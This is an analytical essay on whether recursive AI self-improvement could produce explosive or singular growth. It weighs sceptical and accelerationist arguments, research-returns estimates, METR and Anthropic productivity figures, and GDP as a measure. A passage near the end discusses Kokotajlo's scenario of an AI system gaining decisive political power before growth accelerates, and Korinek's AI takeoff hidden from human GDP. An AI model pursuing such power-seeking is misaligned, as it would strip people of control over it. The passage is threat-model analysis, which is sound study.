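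Chollet also claims that no complex real-world system multiplies by a constant factor in each period. Yudkowsky replies that world GDP is an obvious counterexample. If the economy has kept growing exponentially, every input it needed must have either kept up or become unnecessary, so people must have found ways around one bottleneck after another.

The reply works against Chollet's general claim, which bacteria in fresh medium also refute, but it is less effective against his claim about science. In an economy like Horii's imaginary ones, GDP can grow exponentially while the number of inventions grows linearly, by one per decade. Chollet and Yudkowsky could therefore both be right about the record, since Chollet is counting advances and Yudkowsky is multiplying growth rates. Over the long run, world GDP has grown faster than exponentially, so its departure from a single exponential doesn't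 help Chollet.

Yudkowsky broadly agrees that science has made linear progress recently. He blames bureaucracy, which he doesn't expect to hamper a single AI system, but he gives little evidence for this explanation.

On bottlenecks, he argues that an AI system certainly needs some experience of the world, but not necessarily enough to slow it down much. His main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. In three days it surpassed what people had learned about the game over centuries. Go suits this approach unusually well, because the rules determine who has won and a computer can play millions of games cheaply. By contrast, an AI system that proposes a new way to train AI systems usually has to wait for an expensive experiment to find out whether the idea works.

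Yudkowsky guesses that such delays might limit the speedup in progress to 50-fold if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but had to share ordinary computers.

Thorstad makes the bottleneck argument with a calculation from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit and the rest can't, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. If only half can be sped up, the process becomes at most twice as fast. By the same formula, Yudkowsky's 50-fold guess means that about 2% of the work can't be sped up. Few people dispute that bottlenecks exist, so the important questions are how large they are and whether AI systems can shrink them.

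Most of the slow steps Thorstad lists are physical, such as mining materials, building chip factories and generating electricity. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* suggests that the bottleneck may be the data AI systems learn from. An unavoidable slow step also sets a minimum time for each round of improvement. Ord shows that growth can't reach infinity in finite time unless the time per round shrinks towards zero.

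### Whether ideas get harder to find

Thorstad's most important argument is that research gets harder as the easy discoveries are used up, much as fishing gets harder in a pond that isn't restocked. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Thorstad adds that better researchers don't solve this problem, because the remaining discoveries are harder to make. AI researchers would face the same problem.

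His other main example is Moore's law. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Chips improved exponentially because companies kept increasing that effort.

The effort needed to keep up the pace rose 18-fold, which seems to count strongly against self-improvement but is small compared with the growth in the number of transistors. That number doubled more than 21 times over the same period, a roughly three-million-fold increase, so the required effort rose only about as fast as its fifth root. If chips had designed their successors, and their contribution to research had grown faster than that fifth root, improvement would have sped up despite diminishing returns.

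The philosopher Nick Bostrom models an intelligence explosion by assuming that research effort rises in proportion to the AI's intelligence and that each further improvement gets easier in the same proportion. This makes the returns exponent 2, and in one version intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months. He supports the second assumption with Moore's law, supposing that roughly constant effort produced regular doublings. An earlier draft, Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), objects that the effort wasn't constant. Effort did rise 18-fold, but allowing for this lowers the exponent only from 2 to about 1.8, which still gives hyperbolic growth.

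So diminishing returns in chip research aren't enough to support Thorstad's conclusion, and he also needs his claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He remarks that if intelligence were proportional to the number of transistors, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent since 1972. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved at best linearly.

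Some of that pattern comes from the units. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and the number of days a weather forecast stays useful rises at best with the logarithm of the precision of its starting data, so even exponential improvement would look linear in both fields. Thorstad reasonably asks his opponents to name a better measure of intelligence that has risen exponentially, but without an agreed measure, his own claim that intelligence lags behind computing power is equally hard to test.

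Felten also argues that computing power has grown enormously but changed human life only gradually, because each doubling brings a small gain in the things people care about, such as health. Self-improvement depends instead on how much the ability of one AI system improves the quality of the next, and Felten accepts that nobody can know for sure whether returns diminish as severely there.

The philosopher David Chalmers assumes instead that a more intelligent system is always proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. His evidence is that the computing pioneer Alan Turing was only somewhat more able than an average person but designed something vastly better. Thorstad answers that one case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, can't show that the proportion will hold later. The same limit applies to the sceptics' argument, because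 the later history of drug research can't show how many easy discoveries remain in AI research.

Only Chollet (2012), *The Singularity is not coming*, tries to derive the slowdown from a model. The model treats a scientific field as a hundred possible discoveries, each with a random value from 0 to 100 and requiring a random amount of effort in the same range. Researchers work one after another, and each makes the most valuable set of remaining discoveries that 100 units of effort allow. On average the first contributes 801 points, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet concludes that the value of successive discoveries falls exponentially, so even exponentially growing effort produces only linear progress, and an AI system improving itself with fixed computing power would soon stagnate.

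The simulation doesn't support an exponential decline in researchers' contributions. If the decline were exponential, each contribution would be the same fraction of the previous one, but the second is 39% of the first and the third is 79% of the second. The running totals are 801, 1,111 and 1,357, close to 801 times the square root of the number of researchers. Under Chollet's assumptions, this square-root pattern lasts until about two-thirds of the total value has been found.

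The square root changes both of Chollet's conclusions. If effort grows exponentially, its square root also grows exponentially, at half the rate, so science would progress exponentially until the pool ran low. Chollet also supposes that an AI system works faster in proportion to what it has discovered. With the square root, such a system would progress linearly until the pool ran low, rather than stagnate. If the pool were unlimited, as he mentions in passing, progress would be proportional to effort, and the same AI system would improve exponentially.

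Chollet acknowledges that he chose random values because he had no data, and he grants that progress could be exponential at first if there are enough big discoveries to make. What his model predicts therefore depends on how much there is left to discover about AI, which is still an open question.

### What has happened in AI research so far

The mechanisms that slow tumours and epidemics can't settle that question, so the evidence has to come from AI research. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes that the self-improvement loop needs AI systems to keep producing better successors, each round to bring a larger improvement than the last, and the process not to lose efficiency as it goes. He expects friction to make progress look more linear than exponential in hindsight, though he still expects the changes to be momentous. In *Where's the "intelligence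 explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points to a precedent in programming. Many companies now have AI systems write nearly all their code. They release software moderately faster, but output has not exploded as people had expected, and it is unclear how much users have gained. He expects AI research to go the same way, with people handing over to AI whatever they can specify as a task and keeping the work between tasks, which is hard to specify. He also worries that if everyone relies on similar AI models, their ideas will become more alike, and the field will advance more slowly even though each researcher produces more.

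There is now some evidence of acceleration at one leading AI developer, Anthropic. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a report on the company by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they previously would have in two. It attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic commissioned the report and removed what METR considered its most useful evidence, on the grounds that it might help competitors, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

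Even if the estimate is right, it fits both views. If AI made half of the work almost instantaneous and left the other half unchanged, research would double in speed and then get no faster. But a doubling could also be an early stage of a much larger acceleration.

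## What the feedback equations for AI require

Anthropic's apparent doubling of speed could be a one-time gain or the start of an acceleration, depending on how much each improvement in AI contributes to the next. Economists study this with an equation adapted from growth theory. The same equation can be used to test premise 3, the claim that rapid self-improvement needs exponential or faster growth.

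### From human researchers to AI researchers

The usual starting point is the research equation of Charles Jones, with one more constant than before:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. In work on AI, A usually means the efficiency of the software, or how much AI labour a given amount of computing power can supply.

The constant λ accounts for duplicated effort. Researchers who work at the same time sometimes make the same discovery or get in one another's way, which economists call stepping on toes. If λ is 0.75, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.68 times as fast. The constant β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, which economists call fishing out. If β is 0.5, the percentage growth rate achieved by a fixed group of researchers falls by 29% each time A doubles. Since 1 − β equals φ in the earlier version,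 progress with a fixed number of human researchers is sub-exponential whenever β is above zero.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. If C is the amount of computing power, L = C × A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays fixed, this is the basic growth equation with returns exponent r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is super-exponential if λ > β and sub-exponential if λ < β.

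The same result follows from counting doublings. When A doubles, there are twice as many AI researchers, and together they work 2^λ times as fast. But the next doubling is 2^β times as hard, so it takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last one. In the table, λ is 0.75 and the first doubling takes a year.

| β | r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fifth | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
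| 0.5 | 1.25 | 12 months | 10.1 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 5.2 years |
| 0.75 | 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 10 years |
| 1 | 0.75 | 12 months | 14.3 | 17.0 | 24.0 | 24.6 years |

In the bottom row, ten doublings take almost 25 years because each one takes longer than the last. But if the first doubling took a month instead of a year, all ten would take about two years, even with the same rate of slowing. So premise 3 is false in this model too.

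Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson expect such a fast start. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), they argue that soon after AI can do all AI research, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Progress would speed up a great deal even if it didn't keep accelerating.

Ord points out that the AI researchers in this model become more numerous but no more intelligent. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. Other assumptions favour self-improvement, namely that AI does all the research, that λ and β never change, and that research needs only labour.

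### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers usually estimate the ratio λ/β, which they call the returns to research. They also label it r, but it is different from the returns exponent, which is 1 + λ − β. The two share a threshold of 1, because each is above 1 exactly when the other is. If technology and research effort both grow steadily, the ratio equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of effort.

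*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) applies several methods to the American economy. From 1948 to 2014, total factor productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, a ratio of 0.27. The paper's statistical model gives about 0.25, with a standard error of 0.06, and Bloom and his co-authors had earlier found 0.32. If AI research were like this, self-improvement would soon slow down. With λ at 1 and β at 3.1, the values behind the 0.32 estimate, each doubling would take more than four times as long as the one before.

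For computer chips the ratio is very different, about 5, because research effort rose only about as fast as the fifth root of the number of transistors. Ideas can therefore get harder to find whether the ratio is above or below the threshold.

The American estimate is also uncertain. Productivity and the number of researchers rose so closely together that Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of data provide only about three years' worth of information for estimating λ and β separately. They couldn't rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that adding researchers makes no difference. They conclude that someone who doubts this measure of research effort could reasonably also doubt that ideas are getting harder to find.

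Software has the same measurement problems. A study of chess programs could measure research effort by counting only the people who work on the best ones, or everyone who works on game-playing programs. In a new field the narrower count often grows much faster, which makes the returns look lower. The efficiency of Stockfish, a leading chess program, jumped in 2020 when its developers adopted neural networks. A count of chess programmers would leave out the many people elsewhere who had made neural networks useful.

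For AI, Eth and Davidson compared how fast software improved in several fields with the growth in the number of researchers. They found that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, so the ratio is probably above 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated the ratio for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their ranges include values above and below 1, and they warn that the data on effort and results are very imperfect.

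*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Trammell, 2026) uses a ratio of exactly 1. It assumes that the efficiency of AI software and research effort, which includes computing power as well as people, have both tripled each year. The figure is a rough central guess, and published estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency range from 1.5-fold to tenfold. If effort triples each year, the ratio would range from 0.4 to 2.1.

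### When experiments need computers

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, and companies can't copy computers the way they copy software. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for the final training of models it released, and the rest for experiments and other training runs.

A small change to the model shows how much this matters. Let research effort be

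R = (C × A)^s × E^(1−s)

where E is the computing power available for experiments and s is the importance of labour. If R takes the place of L in Jones's equation and E is fixed, the returns exponent becomes 1 + sλ − β. For growth to accelerate, λ/β must then be above 1/s instead of 1. A company that spends its money well should spend on each input in proportion to its importance, so labour's share of spending is a guide to s. One estimate puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing leading models. With s at one third, λ/β would have to be above 3.

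Forethought replies that better algorithms have also reduced the computing power each experiment needs. If each doubling of A also doubles the number of useful experiments that the same computers can run, E grows in proportion to A and the threshold returns to 1. However, researchers may need larger experiments as their models get larger, which would offset some of this reduction. The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour can substitute for experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

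Another difficulty is that some discoveries are useful only on a large scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the efficiency of early training (pretraining) has improved by about 2.5 times a year for the largest models but only 1.5 times a year for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

where T is the computing power used for training. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A from 100 to a million adds nothing. Progress in software would then stall until companies had more computers. It's also possible that researchers have found mostly large-scale improvements because they expected to have larger computers every year. If computing power stopped growing, they might look for other kinds.

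Computing power need not stay fixed, because more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more computers and data. In a 2026 working paper, Davidson, Basil Halperin and two co-authors developed a general theory of such connected feedback loops. It combines measures of how strongly each input speeds up the growth of every other input into one number, which must be above 1 for growth to accelerate on its own.

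Cunningham and colleagues apply this theory to AI by adding up the contributions of separate loops, so no single loop has to meet the condition by itself. For example, suppose the software loop contributes 0.6, the loop in which AI brings in money for training computers and data contributes 0.3, and the loop in which it brings in money for research computers contributes 0.2. The total is 1.1, so growth accelerates. But the loops that depend on money are slower, because companies have to earn or raise it and then build chips and data centres.

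### Progress in rounds

The equations so far treat self-improvement as continuous, as if each gain immediately helped to produce the next. In reality a company has to design and train a model before it can use it for research. Ord therefore replaces the continuous equation with one that proceeds in rounds:

A after the next round = A now + f(A now)

Here f(A) is the improvement made in one round. Suppose f(A) = A², which corresponds to a returns exponent of 2, and A starts at 1. In the continuous equation dA/dt = A², A becomes infinite at time 1. If each round instead takes one unit of time, A is 2 at time 1, and the next four rounds bring it to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is super-exponential, but A stays finite because only finitely many rounds fit before any date and each adds a finite amount.

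In the continuous equations, only a narrow range of feedback laws gives super-exponential growth without a singularity, where capability becomes infinite in a finite time. If improvement happens in rounds of fixed length instead, no feedback law strong enough for super-exponential growth produces a singularity. For example, if a capability grew by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on, it would be about 310 times its starting level after a year, but it would still be finite after any number of months.

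To reach infinity, the rounds have to get shorter. In the best-known example, from 1985, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff imagined AI systems taking over the design of faster computers. Suppose computer speed doubles in two years. The AI designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

If a round can't take less than some minimum time, growth in the example eventually becomes exponential, though still extremely fast. With a minimum of one month, the first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and every later one takes a month. Computers are 32 times as fast as at the start after 46.5 months, and about 131,000 times as fast a year later.

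Ord proves that two conditions are necessary and sufficient for singular growth in this kind of model. The lengths of the rounds, called generation times, must add up to a finite total, and the improvements must add up to an infinite one. A small change in the generation times can decide whether the first condition holds. If the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, about 12,400 rounds fit into the first ten years, but infinitely many never fit into a finite time. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years instead, infinitely many rounds fit into about 101 years. The improvement in each round can be small, and adding the same amount every time is enough to meet the second condition.

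He doubts that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, and improving the way a model is trained takes months. An AI system might rewrite its scaffold, the software that organizes a model's work, within seconds. But a loop that changes only the scaffold would probably soon run out of improvements.

Ord thinks it plausible that AI will first shorten the rounds, making growth super-exponential. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth would become exponential at a much higher rate, and later it would level off.

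### Intelligence has no agreed unit

Researchers can measure the efficiency of software by how much computing power it needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Intelligence has no comparable unit. People who agree on which of two AI systems is more intelligent could still disagree about whether the difference is 10% or tenfold.

As with chess ratings, the choice of scale can turn exponential growth into linear growth. So the question of whether intelligence grows exponentially may have no answer until someone chooses a scale, and premise 3 has the same problem if it is about intelligence. Singular growth is less sensitive to the choice, because if A reaches infinity at a certain date, so does its logarithm.

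Two common measures of AI progress show how misleading this can be. METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. According to METR's January 2026 figures, it has doubled every 89 days since 2024, or grown about 17-fold a year. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organization Epoch AI, combines the results of many tests into one score. The best score has risen in nearly a straight line since September 2024, by about 14 points a year.

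The time horizon and the index may measure the same progress in different units. The time horizon appears to grow explosively and the index appears to rise at a steady, unremarkable pace, but a time horizon that doubles at regular intervals is also a straight line on a logarithmic scale. On these figures, each doubling corresponds to about 3.4 points on the index.

The index is roughly logarithmic. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that ten times as much training computing power adds about 15 points, so we would expect a steady 14 points a year if computing power and algorithms together improved almost ninefold every year. The straight line doesn't show that progress is slow or that it is easy to sustain.

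A change of pace is more informative because it shows up on both scales. The time horizon has doubled about every 196 days on average since 2019, but more than twice as fast since 2024. Epoch AI found that its index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. AI research assistants are very unlikely to have caused this speedup, because in early 2025, estimates of their effect on engineers' productivity were still not clearly above zero.

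METR's longest tasks for measuring time horizons take a person about 16 hours, and METR considers measurements beyond that unreliable. The best models reached that level in spring 2026, so the time horizon may not reliably show any further acceleration.

Ord argues that even with longer tasks, an infinite time horizon wouldn't mean infinite intelligence. He compares the time horizon to a machine's average time between failures. If a machine fails once every 10 hours, then once every 100, and then never, that average becomes infinite, but only because the machine now works every time. Similarly, an AI system could complete every task of the kinds METR uses and still be bad at learning from experience or thinking of new ideas.

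### How strong the feedback is now

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses the reproduction number from epidemiology to distinguish strong feedback from fast progress. If the number is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger effect in the next round of development, and if it is below 1, the effect fades. More productive researchers can speed up progress without changing this number. The number can also rise above 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, much as an epidemic can begin to spread while there are still few cases.

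Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate how close AI development is to this point. They call growth a self-sustaining acceleration if it would keep speeding up without more people or computing power from outside. In their simplest calibration, this requires

returns to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The first term is their ratio of 1. For the third they use 6.5, the number of points the index rises when the logarithm of computing power rises by 1. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more computing power. The second term therefore has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

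To see whether it does, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic staff have reported that another model, Claude Mythos Preview, makes them about four times as productive. If those 16 points produced the whole fourfold gain, each point added about 9% to productivity, because 1.09^16 is about 4. An average of 15% a point would have required a more than ninefold gain.

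On this estimate, the feedback is a little over half as strong as it needs to be, but it could be much weaker. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and research speeds up less than people's work does when experiments still take time. If labour counts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour raises total effort by only 59%, or about 3% per point. The feedback would then have to be about five times stronger, which is the lower end of Naam's estimate.

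Other assumptions could close the gap. The table shows how the required gain changes with the yearly improvement in software efficiency, assuming research effort triples each year and everything else stays the same.

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Returns to research | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
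| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

At the central estimate, AI development is below the threshold, but at the highest estimate the 9% gain would already be enough to cross it. We therefore can't tell with much confidence from the published figures which side it is on.

The average of 9% could also hide a recent increase. If the first 10 of the 16 points raised productivity by half, the last six would have added about 18% each, which is above the threshold. Nobody has published figures that would show whether this happened, but Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is growing. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), by two of the same authors, calls the calibration "very loose" and says a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

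### What the companies report

Most evidence about AI's help with research comes from companies that build AI. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports Anthropic's statement that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before it introduced its coding agent, Claude Code. Cunningham and colleagues also cite figures from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* showing that the code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, since AI systems may write longer programs, or ones nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

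A more relevant test in the same report compared human researchers' decisions about AI research with Claude's. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. This suggests that AI can help choose what to try as well as write code. But an AI that chooses better at individual steps may still be unable to run a whole research project.

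In an OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026), the median researcher's spending on coding agents at the company rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. OpenAI also reported in July that the share of its research computing power devoted to such work had grown 100-fold in six months. These figures measure what goes into research, and a company may spend more on AI because it is useful, because it has become cheaper to try or because managers encourage it.

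Outside surveys find smaller effects. In a METR survey from early 2026, technical workers estimated that AI made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive. These self-reports are hard to interpret because people may count the time they save on a task but not the time they spend checking the result.

METR has also tested what AI agents can add on their own, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast, and that people needed roughly 16 hours of work for each further 1%. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimized version and up to $10,000 each to improve it, but they made only small contributions. This was a hard test because contestants had already used many of the easy ideas,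 but a company trying to sustain an acceleration would face the same difficulty.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that helps pick apples. A robot that can reach only the lower branches may pick a large share at first, but people still have to pick the apples higher up. Similarly, a new AI system could quickly make many improvements that earlier researchers had not had time for, and then stall. If each new system can reach higher than the last, progress comes in spurts, and its long-run pace depends on how much higher each one reaches.

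The acceleration might also be confined to work that computers can easily check. An AI system can test thousands of ways to make a program faster because it can time each one, but judging whether a new approach will eventually produce a better model takes longer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think self-sustaining acceleration is more likely to come first in narrow skills such as optimizing algorithms, programming and mathematics. It might spread if those skills led to a broader discovery, such as a way for models to learn from far less data.

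An experiment could provide better evidence by giving similar research teams different generations of AI model and comparing how much progress they made with the same computing power. That would measure the effect of capability on research directly, without relying on self-reported productivity. But even a precise measurement above the threshold would apply only to the range of models tested. Ord points out that whether growth becomes singular depends on how returns and generation times behave at every later stage, which no measurement of current models can determine.

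## What GDP can and cannot show about AI

GDP measures AI progress much less directly than an experiment on research teams would, but people on both sides of the argument appeal to it. Premise 2 of the sceptical argument only removes a counterexample. The sceptic's remaining evidence is the rarity of exponential growth in nature, which is weak evidence about AI research. Many people who expect gradual AI progress rely on GDP's smooth path, so discarding GDP would also weaken their case.

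### One record, two forecasts

In *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021), the forum writer John Wentworth says he has heard people argue that AI progress will be smooth because GDP growth has been smooth through several huge changes in technology. He describes them as invoking the "god of straight lines". They expect the line to stay straight because something seems to keep it straight. Moneywise describes a chart from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas that extends 150 years of American income per person to 2050. Income grows 1.9% a year without AI and 2.1% with a modest boost from it. The chart also includes scenarios for a good and a bad singularity.

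In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) asks whether world output could grow by more than 30% a year before 2100, which he calls explosive growth. He uses a longer record to argue that growth could speed up greatly. World growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% a year to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to go from 0.3% to 3%. Simply extending that pattern would bring 30% growth within decades.

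Davidson also suggests that if AI systems could do people's work, extra output could pay for more AI systems, as it once fed more people. That would restart the feedback that broke down when richer families began to have fewer children. For readers who distrust all such models, he adds that the growth rate has risen before for reasons we may not understand, so 120 years of steady growth can't rule out another rise.

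He puts the probability of explosive growth this century above 10%, combining a more than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time with a more than one-in-three chance that explosive growth follows. An appendix gives his own figure as about 30%. In a survey he cites, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year up to 2100. But the organizers had shown them only twentieth-century growth rates and hadn't mentioned advanced AI.

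If GDP is ill-defined, both forecasts lose support, because neither a straight line nor an upward curve in a poorly defined quantity is good evidence about technology. The forecast of acceleration loses somewhat less, because most early growth in world output was population growth, and people are easier to define than output, even if ancient head counts are unreliable. In *Comments on GWP Growth*, a review of Davidson's draft, the economist Anton Korinek warns against extending either trend. He gives the example of living things, which stayed microscopic for billions of years and then grew to the size of dinosaurs; extending that curve would predict animals today tall enough to reach the Moon.

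Arguments from AI research don't depend on GDP, because researchers can measure the efficiency of software without it. Discarding GDP removes some of the best evidence against rapid self-improvement. The low estimates of the returns to research, around 0.3, come from American total factor productivity, which economists calculate from GDP. The estimate of about 5 for computer chips comes from counting transistors, so it doesn't depend on GDP.

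### Whether GDP would hide a jump

Wentworth thinks we can learn almost nothing about AI from the smoothness of GDP, because goods that become very cheap lose nearly all their weight in GDP. He imagines an economy that produces three units of apples and three of brass, each priced at $1. A new technique cuts the price of brass to 10 cents, and brass production rises to 15 units. Total output triples from $6 to $18 when measured at the old prices, but rises by only 36%, from $3.30 to $4.50, when measured at the new ones.

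He argues that if statisticians use recent prices, steady growth mostly reflects the goods that technology has changed least. Even after a massive jump in AI, some goods, such as paintings by the old masters, would still be scarce, and GDP would look smooth.

However, American statisticians use chain-weighting. Wentworth acknowledges this but thinks his conclusion still roughly holds over long periods. In his own example, chain-weighting gives growth of 102% in one year, which is far from smooth.

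Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean* add that a low weight can be correct. If another unit of something is worth very little to people, producing much more of it should add little to GDP. A product that gets cheaper loses its weight only if people stop spending much on it. Suppose people always spent 5% of their money on transistors while the number of transistors rose a trillion-fold. With frequent chaining, that alone would multiply GDP by about four.

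Wentworth's claim is stronger for products that are cheap from the start. The commenter maximkazhenkov imagines a pill that adds 30 years of healthy life. If the pill is expensive at first and gradually gets cheaper, GDP rises as more people buy it. If it sells for almost nothing from the start, it adds little to GDP, which might even fall as hospitals lose patients. He writes that GDP growth "has slow takeoff built in as an assumption". An AI system that companies sold cheaply soon after inventing it could also add little to GDP.

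### Whether GDP would move too late

AI could also have decisive effects before it changes the economy. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Kokotajlo focuses mainly on the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He thinks this could easily happen years before GDP growth speeds up.

Kokotajlo's main reason is that taking power may require different abilities from running an economy, and far fewer copies of the AI. A system that costs $10,000 an hour would be too expensive to replace most workers, but one copy might be enough to guide a political faction. Speeding up the world economy could take years, because it means designing products, building factories and competing with established companies. Cortés, by comparison, conquered Mexico in two years. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated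 the oceans, but in Kokotajlo's reading world economic growth didn't really accelerate until about 1850.

Kokotajlo grants that his arguments aren't conclusive and that the point of no return might come after growth speeds up. He also warns against relying on the colonial analogy, and poor estimates of world output before 1820 weaken it further. Another reply is that developing powerful AI costs so much that some of its effects should appear in GDP first, as investment. But that investment wouldn't show whether a dangerous system was close, so his warning against taking comfort from ordinary growth figures still holds.

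Korinek suggests that GDP might never show an AI takeoff. He imagines humans living on one island and AIs on another. The humans sell oil and buy remarkable AI services, but those services are a small part of what they consume, and oil keeps getting more expensive. Human GDP rises slowly while output on the AI island nearly doubles every year. GDP counts final goods for people, so most of what an AI system uses, such as electricity and server maintenance, is an intermediate cost. Korinek calls stagnant human GDP during an AI takeoff one of his central scenarios.

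But Korinek notes that new server farms are capital goods, which do count towards GDP. If the AI economy grew by building more data centres and robots in a country, that investment would show up in the country's GDP.

### Robots that build robots

The simplest argument for explosive growth doesn't require AI systems to improve. Suppose robots can do every job, including building robots. Let K be the number of robots and A the number of new robots that one robot could build in a year if it did nothing else. Total output, measured in robots, is A × K. If the economy saves a share s of its output and invests it in robots, it adds s × A × K robots a year. Dividing by K gives the growth rate:

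growth rate = s × A

With a saving rate of 20% and robots that can each build one copy a year, output grows by 20% a year. If each robot can build five copies, output grows by 100% a year. If 10% of the robots wear out every year, growth is 10 percentage points lower in both cases. The returns exponent is exactly 1, as it is for bacteria in fresh medium, because adding robots doesn't reduce what each one produces. Ordinary machines can't produce such growth by themselves, because they need workers and companies can't manufacture workers.

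If the robots' design also improves, A rises and growth is super-exponential until A reaches its physical maximum. Trammell thinks this maximum is extremely high, because some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year with enough resources.

Growth can also accelerate even when adding machines alone brings diminishing returns. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) describes a calculation by the economic forecasters Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who count AI workers as capital. In their calculation, output rises with capital to the power α. Extra output also funds more research, which adds about 0.32 to the exponent if the returns to research are 0.32. Growth therefore accelerates if α is above about 0.68, because the combined exponent is then above 1. Returns of 0.32 are too low for the research loop to sustain itself without the growth of capital.

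In a 2023 review, Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks, slow automation and the difficulty of getting AI systems to do what people want. They thought most of the objections were unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but that nobody should be highly confident of it, partly because the intensity of regulation, physical bottlenecks and the speed of automation remain open questions.

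The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, objects that a feedback loop in one industry need not speed up the whole economy. A pizzeria might use its profits to make pizza more efficiently, but eventually people would have enough pizza and buy hamburgers instead. The think tank also argues that people have to buy what the machines produce, or companies will end up with capacity that nobody uses. This point is weaker in the short run, because GDP counts new machines as investment before anyone buys what they make. But companies would probably not keep investing for long without customers.

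The foundation nevertheless expects an intelligence explosion. It thinks AI will speed up science and cause a large but temporary rise in growth, without sustained growth of 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu hold nearly the opposite view. *AGI is still 30 years away*, their interview with Dwarkesh Patel, presents them as convinced that explosive economic growth is coming but doubtful about an intelligence explosion. Besiroglu compares the term to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion", because many other changes mattered too. The two have a commercial interest in the subject because they founded a company that aims to automate all work. But their view is coherent, since output in the robot model can explode even if robots never improve.

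### Trammell's range of forecasts

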